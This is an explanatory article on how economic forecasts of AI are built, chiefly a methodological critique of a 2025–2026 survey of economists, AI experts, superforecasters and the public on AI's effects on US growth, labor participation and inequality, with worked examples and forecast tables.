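# Forecasting the economic effects of AI: surveys of economists, task-based estimates and growth models

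## What an economic forecast about AI has to estimate

Economic forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how much the technology will change what an economy produces, how many people work in it and who receives the income. Economists, banks, international organizations and AI research groups have published many such forecasts since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the results differ widely. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), lists fourteen. The lowest, by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, has AI adding 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The highest come from models in which the economy grows by 18 percent a year (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh) or 30 percent (the research group Epoch AI). For comparison, the US economy grew by about 2.4 percent a year in the five years to 2025.

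That gap exists partly because forecasters disagree about the future, and partly because they measure different things or answer different questions. Readers need to know how forecasters produce their numbers to tell these two causes apart.

### Three estimates in one number

Anyone who forecasts the economic effects of AI has to estimate what AI systems will be able to do, how widely and quickly people will use them, and how that use will affect output and jobs. Even a single growth figure for 2035 depends on assumptions about all three, whether or not the forecaster states them. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study built on a survey of economists and other experts, similarly describes such forecasts as unavoidably joint forecasts of capabilities and diffusion. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and jobs after it becomes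 available.

Radiology shows why a forecast has to estimate AI's capability, adoption and economic effect separately. AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), but a hospital that wants to use it must first deal with device regulation, malpractice liability and insurers' reimbursement codes. Adoption therefore lags well behind capability, and such lags can last decades. The same commentary gives figures of 40 years for electrification and 20 for computerization. Even after adoption, the economic effect is uncertain, because a hospital that reads images faster might scan more patients or employ fewer radiologists.

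An invented example shows how much a single estimate can change a forecast. Ana and Ben are both forecasting how much AI will raise productivity over ten years. They agree that AI will be able to do tasks that account for 40 percent of the economy's costs, and that it cuts the cost of a task by 30 percent wherever firms use it. Ana expects firms to use it for 10 percent of those tasks by then, while Ben expects 80 percent. Multiplying the three figures gives Ana a productivity gain of 1.2 percent and Ben a gain of 9.6 percent, which is eight times as large.

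Using the same arithmetic, two people can reach the same forecast from very different assumptions. Someone who thinks that AI will be able to do 80 percent of tasks, but that firms will use it for only a tenth of them, arrives at 2.4 percent. So does someone who thinks that AI will be able to do just 20 percent of tasks and that firms will use it for two fifths of those. News of a much more capable model would give only the second person a strong reason to revise the forecast.

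Multiplying the parts together is a simplification because they depend on each other. More capable systems may spread faster, and AI Frontiers raises the possibility that AI will speed up its own adoption by automating compliance work and regulatory approvals.

### What the forecasts measure

GDP growth is the yearly percentage increase in the inflation-adjusted value of everything an economy produces. It can rise because people work more hours or because each hour yields more. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, and it rises for two reasons of its own: workers get more capital (machines, buildings, software), or the same workers and capital together produce more than before. For the latter, economists use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists calculate its growth as whatever is left of output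 growth once they have subtracted the contributions of labor and capital. In approximate form:

GDP growth = growth in hours worked + growth in labor productivity

Growth in labor productivity = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

Suppose that capital receives a third of income, TFP grows by 1 percent a year, capital per hour by 1.5 percent and hours by 0.5 percent. Labor productivity then grows by 1.5 percent, with 1 point from TFP and 0.5 points from capital (a third of 1.5). Adding the growth in hours gives GDP growth of 2 percent. If an aging population stopped the growth in hours, AI would have to add half a percentage point to productivity growth to keep GDP growth at 2 percent.

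Confusing these measures can make forecasts seem to disagree more than they do. When TFP rises, investment becomes more profitable and firms add capital, so in the long run labor productivity rises by more than TFP does, by a factor of about 1.5 if capital's share is a third (1 divided by 1 − 1/3). Goldman Sachs projected a gain of 1.5 percentage points a year in labor productivity. The OECD, by Cunningham's summary, projected 0.25 to 0.6 points for TFP, which corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points for labor productivity. The gap is therefore smaller than it appears in AI Frontiers, which compares the 1.5 with an OECD figure of barely more than 0.5 and attributes the difference to different views of how quickly institutions can absorb AI. The figures at the two extremes of Cunningham's list aren't directly comparable either, because Acemoglu's is an addition to TFP growth and the 30 percent in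 Epoch's model is the growth rate of world output.

The most familiar measure of jobs is the unemployment rate, the share of the labor force that has no job. The labor force consists of people who have a job or are looking for one, and the labor force participation rate is the share of adults who belong to it. The distinction matters if AI displaces people permanently, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Among 1,000 adults, if 594 work, 26 are looking for work and 380 do neither, participation is 62 percent and unemployment is 4.2 percent, roughly the current US rates. If 50 of the workers lose their jobs to AI and look for new ones, unemployment rises to 12.3 percent and participation does not change. If all 50 then give up looking for good, unemployment falls back to 4.6 percent, while participation drops to 57 percent and stays there.

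Karger and colleagues use the participation rate as their main labor market measure partly for this reason, and also because it moves much less with the business cycle. But the rate also falls when people retire or go back to college. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), which prepares projections for the US Congress, projects that participation will decline from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent, so a forecaster has to separate the effect of AI from a decline that demographers expect anyway. The rate also falls by the same amount whether a person stops working because AI pushed them out or because their shares rose in value.

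Finally, a forecast has to estimate the labor share, the fraction of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. How growth affects workers' living standards depends on this share. If national income doubles from 100 to 200 while the labor share falls from 60 to 40 percent, workers' total income rises from 60 to 80, though owners gain more. If the share falls to 25 percent, workers' total income drops to 50. Eight of the fourteen estimates on Cunningham's list come with no discussion of the labor share.

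### Levels and growth rates

Forecasters state the effect of AI on growth in percentage points, since a rise from 2 to 3 percent a year can be described as a rise of one point or of 50 percent. Because growth compounds, a few tenths of a point make more difference over time than they seem to, and so does the gap between 2 and 5 percent growth.

An economy that grows at a rate *g* for *n* years becomes (1 + *g*)ⁿ times as large. Total income therefore doubles in 15 years if it grows 4.7 percent a year, and increases tenfold in the same period if it grows 16.6 percent a year.

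| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.4 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 1.7 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2.0 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

US growth averaged 4.06 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, during the long boom after the Second World War. Even a forecast that income will double in 15 years implies faster growth than that, about 4.7 percent a year.

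A forecaster may also report a level, meaning how much larger the economy will be by some date than it would have been without AI. The annual growth rate this implies depends on the number of years and which years they are. Alex Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in 2025 that AI would raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. That is about 0.15 percentage points of extra growth a year over the first ten years, but less than 0.04 points a year between 2055 and 2075.

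Economists say a technology has a level effect when it moves the economy to a higher path, after which growth returns to about its old rate. In the usual account, earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity mostly had level effects. A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate. The main argument for expecting one from AI is that AI might take over research, so that the supply of new ideas would no longer depend on the number of human researchers. The two effects can be hard to tell apart in a decade of data, but over fifty years they lead to very different levels of output.

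### Unconditional and conditional forecasts

An unconditional forecast takes into account all possible outcomes, including the forecaster's uncertainty about AI progress. A conditional forecast assumes that a stated scenario comes true. Suppose a forecaster sees a one-in-five chance of AI so capable that the economy would grow by 5 percent a year, and otherwise expects 2 percent. The 5 and 2 percent figures are conditional forecasts. If the unconditional forecast is an average weighted by probability, it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 percent. If it is a median, the value that growth is equally likely to be above or below, it will be close to 2 percent, and the high-growth scenario will have little effect on it.

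A forecaster can therefore believe that AI could transform the economy and still give an unconditional forecast near the historical trend. A conditional forecast applies only if its assumptions hold, so reading one as a prediction is a mistake. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent figure depends on the assumption that machines can do all work within 20 years. Epoch's 30 percent figure comes from its model's default settings, and the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not predict such growth for the United States over the next ten years.

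The difference between conditional forecasts of growth under fast and slow AI progress may not be due to AI alone. Karger and colleagues warn that worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways. They might have cheaper energy or fewer trade wars, for instance, and subtracting one forecast from the other would wrongly count the benefits as effects of AI.

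### The ordinary baseline

To judge whether a forecast of 2.5 percent growth is high or low, readers have to compare it with what forecasters already expected. Karger and colleagues compared nine official and private forecasts of average US growth for 2025–2029. Eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent a year, and the ninth, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, was 2.8 percent. For the late 2040s they used two forecasts, of 1.3 and 1.6 percent.

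Newer projections are a little higher for the next few years. In December 2026 the median policymaker in the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2026) expected fourth-quarter-to-fourth-quarter growth of 2.9 percent in 2026, 2.5 percent in 2027, 2.2 percent in 2028 and 2.3 percent in 2029. The median longer-run projection was 2.2 percent, up from 2.0 percent in September. The 32 private forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) expected 2.1 to 2.4 percent over the same four years. The other long-range forecasts are older and somewhat lower. Forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's Livingston Survey of December 2025 expected an average of 2.0 percent over ten years, and CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), published in February, projects 2.2 percent in 2026 and then an average of 1.8 percent through 2036. The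 White House is again the outlier, with an expectation of 3.0 percent that AEI, a Washington think tank, contrasts with CBO's 1.8 percent.

A reasonable baseline at the end of 2026 is therefore 2.1 to 2.5 percent a year for 2027 to 2029, and 1.8 to 2.2 percent over ten years or more. A forecast of 2.5 percent for the late 2020s was about half a point above the older figures but is at most 0.4 points above the newer ones.

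All of these forecasts are for an economy that uses AI. CBO expects wider adoption of generative AI to speed up productivity growth, while slow growth of the labor supply holds back economic growth as the population ages. According to AEI, CBO's projection includes a boost to productivity growth of 0.1 percentage points from AI. Adding an estimate of AI's effect to CBO's baseline therefore counts that 0.1 points twice. The error is trivial compared with a forecast of 18 percent growth, but it is larger than the whole effect that Acemoglu estimates.

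### Models and surveys

One of the two main ways forecasters get their numbers is by building a model. They make assumptions about what share of work AI can do, how much it saves and how quickly firms adopt it, then use equations to calculate output, wages or employment. Anyone can inspect and change the assumptions, but the result doesn't account for anything the modeler leaves out, such as a trade war or a new kind of product.

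Other forecasters survey economists, AI specialists or people with a record of accurate forecasting, sometimes giving them scenarios to consider, and combine the answers into one figure. Respondents can draw on anything they know, including things that no model contains, but outsiders can follow only the reasoning that respondents write down.

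## How a survey of economists is turned into a forecast

In a survey that Karger and colleagues carried out between October 2025 and February 2026, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. To produce this figure, the researchers had to decide whom to invite, how to describe future AI, which answers to discard and how to combine the rest. Some of these decisions changed the results noticeably.

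### Who answered

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147, or 3 percent, completed the survey. After removing people who did not meet the criteria, they had 69 economists and 52 AI experts. An economist needed a PhD in economics or a related field, a job as an economist in an OECD country, and either a minimum number of citations or a post at one of the top 100 economics institutions. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 at think tanks or similar organizations. Recruiting was hardest at the companies, where the 27 came from a list of about 2,200 names, some of them duplicates.

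Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions, were much more willing to take part. The researchers knew them from earlier projects, and 38 of the 54 they approached participated. Of 1,395 members of the public, 401 participated.

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who reply think like the people who don't. The forecasts of those who didn't reply are unknown, but their careers are public, so Karger and colleagues compared the two groups. Economists with more than 20 years of experience made up 57 percent of those invited but 26 percent of those who took part. The share of North Americans fell from 55 percent of those invited to 35 percent of participants, and the share of economists with more than 10,000 citations fell from 26 to 10 percent. The researchers had also invited a group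 of well-known economists, including every living Nobel laureate in the field, and hoped that 50 of them would take part, but only two did.

To correct for this, they weighted the economists by raking, which adjusts the weights until the sample matches the invitation list, here in years of experience and continent. An economist with more than 20 years of experience has to count for about 2.2 people (57 divided by 26), and one with ten years or less for about half a person. The largest weight was 13 times the smallest. About 18 senior economists therefore have 57 percent of the total weight, so a few unusual answers among them can change the result.

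The weights made little difference to the forecasts of GDP growth. The unconditional median stayed at 2.5 percent, and the median for 2050 under rapid AI progress fell from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. The weights had a larger effect on labor force participation. Under rapid progress, the median forecast for 2050 was 58 percent without weights and 55 percent with them. Participation is 62 percent today, so the weights turn a forecast drop of 4 points into one of 7. The researchers point out that this change is well within the economists' own uncertainty, but the published figure still depends heavily on the weights.

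Reweighting corrects only for the traits that the researchers weight on. With 69 people, they could weight on only two, so the sample still has too few famous and highly cited economists. A more serious problem is that the economists who replied may see AI differently from those who declined. The survey took eight hours on average, and economists who consider AI a passing fashion may have been less willing to take it. If the senior economists who replied are more impressed by AI than those who declined, counting each of them 2.2 times makes the error larger. The researchers did not reweight the AI experts, superforecasters or members of the public, so those results describe only the people who answered.

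### The scenarios

Before forecasting the economy, respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030. The descriptions give concrete milestones for research, problem-solving, creativity, robotics and agency (carrying out long tasks independently).

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Quick but incremental advances in solar cells or fusion parts, with human assistants | Years of research in months, weeks or days |
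| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels fit to publish after normal editing | Pulitzer-caliber novels |
| Agency | Simple tasks of an hour or less | Business projects lasting several days | Running a company as well as a highly competent CEO |
| Driving | No car that can drive everywhere | Robotaxis that go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis 99.9 percent safer than human drivers |
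| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Load one in any US home, as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |

An AI system counts as having a capability only if it is about as reliable as people who do the task for a living and its computing cost is no higher than what a suitable professional would have earned in 2025 for the same working time. The system doesn't have to be in use. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI out of work it is able to do, and left them to judge how much.

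Respondents then imagined a panel of experts at the end of 2030 and estimated the probability that the panel would most often choose each scenario as the best match. This gives the researchers a way to settle the answer later, but the probabilities combine uncertainty about AI with uncertainty about the panel. A respondent may be fairly sure what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still be unsure how a panel would label it.

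The panel also has to choose one of the three scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) criticized this framing in a related survey by one of the organizations behind the study. Someone who expects AI to stall well short of the slow scenario can still only choose "slow", so the probability of that scenario includes cases in which AI does not reach its milestones. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, which probably matters more for growth forecasts. One economist who assumes "rapid" progress may picture AI that just meets the description, while another pictures AI far beyond it, and their growth forecasts can differ for that reason alone.

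Each scenario also combines cognitive work with robotics, though the two may progress at different speeds. AI could outdo the best software engineers by 2030 while robots still struggle in an unfamiliar kitchen. Karger and colleagues told respondents to expect some unevenness and to pick the scenario that fitted best overall. From the written explanations, they concluded that most people who departed from the descriptions expected faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This is reassuring about whether respondents understood the scenarios alike, but it also suggests that some based their "rapid" forecasts on weaker robots than the text describes. Those forecasts may understate the full scenario's effect on manual jobs.

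The growth forecasts and the scenarios also have different end dates. The "2030" forecast is for average annual growth from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, whereas the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. The growth period therefore ends almost a year before the AI in the scenario has to exist. An economist who expected such AI to arrive in mid-2030 and immediately double the growth rate would have no reason to raise the 2030 forecast. The 2030 figures for rapid progress are therefore forecasts of growth in the years leading up to very capable AI.

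The 2050 forecasts cover average growth from 2045 to 2050, but the scenarios specify AI's abilities only for 2030. A respondent who assumes slow progress until 2030 can still expect AI to reach the rapid scenario's milestones by 2040, which would shrink the difference between their 2050 forecasts under the slow and rapid scenarios.

### The numbers respondents gave and the numbers they saw

For GDP growth and labor force participation, Karger and colleagues asked respondents for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their forecasts. A person who answers 1, 2.5 and 4 percent for GDP growth sees a 10 percent chance of growth below 1 percent, an even chance of growth above or below 2.5 percent, and a 10 percent chance of growth above 4 percent. Respondents gave all three percentiles for their unconditional forecast and for the rapid scenario, but only the 50th for the slow and moderate scenarios.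 For total factor productivity they gave only the 50th percentile, so the survey did not measure how uncertain they were about it.

Respondents answered while looking at a chart of past values of the variable they were forecasting. The researchers concede that the chart may have kept forecasts too close to those values. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and it occurs even when the numbers are irrelevant. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 percent among those who had seen it stop at 65.

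Past growth, unlike a random number, is good evidence about future growth, so economists whose forecasts stay close to it may be using good judgment rather than anchoring on the chart. The researchers would have needed a second group that answered without the chart to tell the two apart. They report no such comparison, so how much the chart affected the forecasts is unknown.

The chart of growth rates may have lowered some forecasts and raised others. It ran from 0 to 5 percent, which probably discouraged people from answering 10 or 20 percent under rapid progress. If it influenced the unconditional forecasts for the late 2040s, it may well have raised them. The baseline projections for those years are no higher than 1.6 percent, while the economists' median is 2.5 percent, far closer to the recent average of 2.4 percent on the chart.

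Next to the question about the three scenarios, the researchers printed the average answers that an earlier panel of 361 experts had given to a similar question: 29.8 percent for slow, 47.9 percent for moderate and 22.3 percent for rapid progress. The economists' average for the moderate scenario was within a percentage point of the panel's, but their averages for slow and rapid progress differed from the panel's by eight or nine points, so they did not just copy the printed figures.

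The layout could have had the opposite effect on the conditional forecasts. A respondent who sees boxes for slow, moderate and rapid progress may feel that the answers should differ, even if they think AI hardly affects growth. Giving each respondent only one scenario, chosen at random, would avoid this, but it would require three times as many respondents for the same number of answers, and economists were already scarce.

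### Checking the answers

People who fill in dozens of boxes make mistakes, and some hold contradictory beliefs, so Karger and colleagues ran seven checks on the answers. Several catch typing errors, such as GDP growth above 30 percent a year or shares of the labor force that add up to more than 100 percent. Others compare the conditional forecasts with the unconditional one.

An economist might give the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of 40, 50 and 10 percent, with median growth forecasts of 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent. Weighting the forecasts by the probabilities gives 0.8 + 1.3 + 0.33, or about 2.4 percent. The economist's unconditional median forecast could still be 2.5 percent, since medians don't average exactly, but it couldn't be 3.5 percent, because one of the three scenarios has to come true and none has a median that high.

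The researchers emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers failed a check and invited them to review those answers, offering $50 to those who spent substantial time on it. They then discarded only the answers in which the unconditional forecast still lay outside the range of the conditional ones. This changed the results little, with the economists' median growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress falling from 3.5 to 3.3 percent.

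One check flagged anyone whose answers implied that AI would move a variable in the opposite direction to the one that more than 85 percent of respondents expected. An economist who thinks AI will draw people into the labor force, for example, may be wrong but isn't being inconsistent. The organizers emailed those respondents and told them to keep their answers if they meant them. Even so, an email about an unusual answer nudges people toward the majority view, and it may account for some of the agreement in the final figures.

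A stricter test came later, when the researchers wanted each respondent's full range of expectations and not just three points. For GDP growth, they fitted a normal distribution (a bell curve) to each person's three percentiles, once for the unconditional forecast and once for the rapid scenario. From these two curves and the person's probability of rapid progress, they calculated what the person must believe about the remaining cases, slow and moderate progress together. The calculation uses the variance, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If *p* is the probability of rapid progress, then

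overall variance = *p* × variance if rapid + (1 − *p*) × variance if not rapid + *p*(1 − *p*) × (difference between the two averages)²

The only unknown in this equation is the variance of growth if progress is not rapid. For some respondents it comes out negative, which is impossible. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance. Her 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 percent in the unconditional forecast, and 3.6, 5 and 6.4 percent in the rapid scenario. Her overall variance is 0.6, but the variance within the rapid scenario and the difference between the scenarios' averages already contribute 1.8. The missing variance has a weight of 0.8, so it would have to be about −1.5. Her forecasts conflict even without the equation. She gives growth a 90 percent chance of exceeding 3.6 percent if progress is rapid, so the overall chance of growth above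 3.6 percent must be at least 90 percent of 20 percent, or 18 percent. Yet her unconditional forecast leaves only a 10 percent chance of growth above 3.5 percent.

Karger and colleagues report in the text of their paper that 11 to 21 percent of the economists' distributions were impossible in this sense, depending on the question and the year, but a table in the appendix gives a range of 6 to 16 percent. Among the general public, the share reached 42 percent for one question. The researchers excluded these respondents from their analysis of disagreement but kept them in the headline medians.

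They name two possible causes, muddled beliefs and a badly fitting curve. The second can produce false alarms among the people whose views are most interesting. Suppose an economist sees a 5 percent chance of rapid progress, with growth of about 10 percent a year, and otherwise expects a bell curve around 2.2 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point. These beliefs are consistent. His correct unconditional 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 0.9, 2.3 and 3.8 percent, which barely reflect the boom because its 5 percent chance lies beyond the 90th percentile. A bell curve through those three numbers has a variance of about 1.3, but the small chance of a boom alone requires about 3, so the test would reject him. The median economist in the survey gave rapid progress a probability of 10 percent, so such cases may not be rare. A question about the 99th percentile, or about the chance of growth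 above 10 percent, would have revealed such beliefs.

### Combining the answers

The researchers combined forecasts in two ways. For their headline figures, they took the weighted median of all the 10th-percentile answers, then did the same for the 50th and the 90th. To study disagreement, they pooled the whole distributions, which is equivalent to picking a forecaster at random and then drawing a growth rate from that person's distribution.

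In an invented example, two forecasters are both confident, but Clara expects growth of about 2 percent and David expects about 6 percent. With only two forecasts, the median is the midpoint, about 4 percent.

| Growth per year | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| David | 5.0% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| Median of each percentile | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
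| Pooled distributions | 1.3% | 4.0% | 6.7% |

Both methods give a central forecast of 4 percent. But the medians imply an 80 percent chance of growth between 3 and 5 percent, while Clara and David each put that chance at about 10 percent. The pooled distribution keeps it at 10 percent and puts nearly all the remaining probability around 2 percent and around 6 percent, so readers can see that the forecasters disagree.

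The evidence that Karger and colleagues cite suggests that combining percentiles is more accurate than pooling. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler compared the two approaches and found reasons to expect better forecasts from combining percentiles. Ranjan and Gneiting showed that even when people's forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fall inside their 80 percent ranges 80 percent of the time, the pooled forecast is not. Its range is too wide because it includes the differences between people as well as each person's uncertainty.

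This argument assumes that the individual ranges are about right. If experts are overconfident, as people often are, their ranges are too narrow and the extra width from pooling helps. Nobody knows whether these economists' ranges are too narrow, because no one has a track record of forecasting growth under very capable AI. The median is a sensible choice for a single best estimate of growth, but a government that wants to know whether a serious minority of experts expects something extreme would learn more from the pooled distribution.

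The methods' results differ less for the survey than for Clara and David, because most economists gave similar answers. For growth up to 2030 under rapid progress, the median of the economists' 10th percentiles is 1.2 percent and the median of their 90th percentiles is 5.5 percent. The pooled distribution has a 10th percentile of 1.2 percent and a 90th percentile of 6.4 percent.

Other surveys of economists also combine each percentile separately. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), a commentary on a poll of macroeconomists published in December, charts the median growth forecast alongside the respondents' average 10th and average 90th percentiles. Outliers affect averages more than medians. If three people give 90th percentiles of 4, 5 and 30 percent, the median is 5 and the average is 13. Using the median protects a survey from typing errors and eccentric answers, but it would also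 hide the 30 percent answer even if that respondent had good reason to expect explosive growth.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check yet

Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour for a self-reported five to ten hours of work, and superforecasters $60 an hour. Members of the public got $30, later $40. They also gave prizes for the best written explanations: ten of $500 for experts, two of $500 for superforecasters and twenty of $100 for the public. None of these payments depended on whether the forecasts came true.

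The prizes encourage people to think a question through and write down their reasons. The researchers had a language model list the factors mentioned in these explanations, corrected the list by hand, and had a second model count how often each factor came up. But a prize for explanations favors people who argue well, even if their forecasts turn out to be wrong.

When the answer to a question will soon be known, a sponsor can do better with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people earn the most, on average, by stating what they really believe. For a 90th percentile, the rule deducts 0.9 for every percentage point by which growth exceeds the answer and 0.1 for every point by which it falls short. Someone who answers 4 percent loses 1.8 if growth turns out to be 6 percent, but only 0.2 if it is 2 percent. Raising the answer therefore increases expected earnings as long as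 growth has more than a 10 percent chance of exceeding it, so the best answer is the 90th percentile.

Such a rule is close to useless for 2050 forecasts. To a person who can earn 5 percent a year on savings, a $500 prize in 2050 is worth about $155 today, and some respondents are over 65 and may not live to collect it. The prize's value also depends on the outcome being forecast. It would mean little if AI had made everyone rich, and nothing if human economic activity had ceased, a possibility the researchers told respondents to enter as a change of −100 percent. Conditional forecasts are harder still to score, because at most one of the three scenarios will come true and the forecasts for at least two can never be checked.

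The simplest of several partial remedies is to ask the same people about the near future as well. The survey included questions on unemployment and inflation in March 2026, on GDP and productivity growth over the following year, and on the revenue of the largest AI company at the end of 2026. Researchers can score those answers and give more weight to the people who did well. Karger and colleagues also intend to find out over time which group's forecasts were the most accurate. It is uncertain whether people who predict near-term inflation well will also predict the economy of 2050 well, because the long-range forecast depends much more on how technology changes an economy.

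Another method, reciprocal scoring, pays people for predicting the answers of a separate group of skilled forecasters, so the sponsor can pay as soon as that group has finished. The incentive works well if both groups try to work out the truth because it is their best guide to what the others will say. It fails when everyone shares the same misconception, and it penalizes anyone who knows something the other group does not.

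The Bayesian truth serum, devised by Drazen Prelec of MIT, addresses that last weakness. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that prove more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30 percent of economists say growth will exceed 5 percent in the late 2040s, but the group predicted that only 15 percent would. Those 30 percent score well even though they are a minority. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence that others share it. They therefore expect that opinion to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so each of them can expect to score highest by answering honestly. However, the method rewards economists for reporting what they sincerely believe AI will do to growth even if they are wrong.

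## What the economists forecast, and what they disagree about

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect AI to become much more capable by 2030, but the US economy to grow at close to its usual rate. On average, they gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 percent, the moderate scenario 47.4 percent and the rapid scenario 14.0 percent. The average probability of rapid progress was 16.1 percent among AI experts, 12.6 percent among superforecasters and 18.1 percent among members of the public. Individual economists differ much more than these group averages do. A quarter of them gave rapid progress 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. For slow progress, the middle half of their answers ranged from 17 to 60 percent.

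### The forecasts

The economists' median forecasts are below, all in percent. The growth rates are annual averages over the five years ending at the start of 2030 or 2050. The labor share is for nonfarm businesses, and the wealth share is the percentage of household wealth that the richest 10% of households own.

| Outcome | Latest value | Year | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
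| GDP growth | 2.4 | 2030 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| | | 2050 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| TFP growth | 1.0 | 2030 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| | | 2050 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Labor force participation | 62.6 | 2030 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 59.3 |
| | | 2050 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 55.0 |
| Unemployment | 4.0 | 2030 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| | | 2050 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Labor share | 55.5 | 2030 | 54.3 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 52.0 |
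| | | 2050 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| Wealth share of the top tenth | 71.2 | 2030 | 73.2 | 72.0 | 73.5 | 75.0 |
| | | 2050 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect large changes, most of which have some precedent. Growth of 3.5 percent would be slower than in the long postwar boom. Participation was last below 60 percent for a whole year in the 1960s, before women joined the labor force in large numbers. The richest tenth last owned 80 percent of wealth in the late 1930s. The economists forecast little change in unemployment in any scenario, even where participation falls by 7 points, so they evidently expect most of the people who lose or give up work to stop looking for it.

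Fewer working hours would hold back GDP growth. For the late 2040s, the economists' median forecast for labor productivity growth is 2.5 percent a year unconditionally and 4.0 percent under rapid progress. Subtracting these figures from the GDP forecasts implies roughly constant hours in the first case and hours falling by about half a percent a year in the second. These estimates are rough because the medians come from separate questions, but they suggest that AI raises output per hour by more than the GDP forecasts show.

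The typical household would receive a small part of the gain from rapid progress. If growth changes steadily between 2030 and 2045, the rapid-scenario medians lead to a GDP of $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25 percent more than the unconditional medians do. The economists' median forecast for the median household's real income is only 7 percent higher under rapid progress than unconditionally ($100,000 compared with $93,175). This fits their forecast that, under rapid progress, the labor share falls to 45 percent and the richest tenth's share of wealth rises. They expect little effect on life satisfaction. On a scale from 0 to 10, their median forecasts for 2050 are 6.7 under slow progress, about the current level, and 6.5 under moderate or rapid progress.

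If AI progresses rapidly, the economists' median forecast is that business and analytical occupations will make up 20 percent of the labor force in 2050, barely down from 20.4 percent today. They expect skilled trades and industrial jobs to shrink from 12.7 to 8 percent, and care and service jobs to grow from 46 to 57 percent. The rapid scenario includes very capable robots, which helps to explain the decline in industrial work. Superforecasters and AI experts expect business and analytical work to shrink more, to 16 and 18 percent respectively.

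The other groups' medians are below, with the unconditional forecast before the slash and the forecast under the rapid scenario after it. Some medians in the paper's charts differ from these by a few tenths of a point.

| Outcome (percent) | Year | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2030 | 2.5 / 3.7 | 2.5 / 3.7 | 2.4 / 3.5 |
| | 2050 | 3.0 / 5.3 | 2.5 / 4.0 | 3.0 / 4.5 |
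| TFP growth | 2030 | 1.2 / 1.9 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 |
| | 2050 | 1.7 / 2.5 | 1.0 / 2.2 | 1.3 / 2.5 |
| Labor force participation | 2030 | 61.3 / 60.0 | 62.0 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 60.2 |
| | 2050 | 59.7 / 54.0 | 58.2 / 54.6 | 60.0 / 58.0 |
| Unemployment | 2030 | 4.8 / 7.0 | 4.6 / 6.0 | 4.3 / 5.4 |
| | 2050 | 5.0 / 8.0 | 5.0 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 6.0 |
| Labor share | 2030 | 54.0 / 50.0 | 54.0 / 52.0 | 55.0 / 52.0 |
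| | 2050 | 49.6 / 40.0 | 50.5 / 45.5 | 53.0 / 48.0 |
| Wealth share of the top tenth | 2030 | 72.9 / 75.0 | 72.1 / 74.4 | 72.0 / 75.0 |
| | 2050 | 75.0 / 80.1 | 74.5 / 75.0 | 75.0 / 80.0 |

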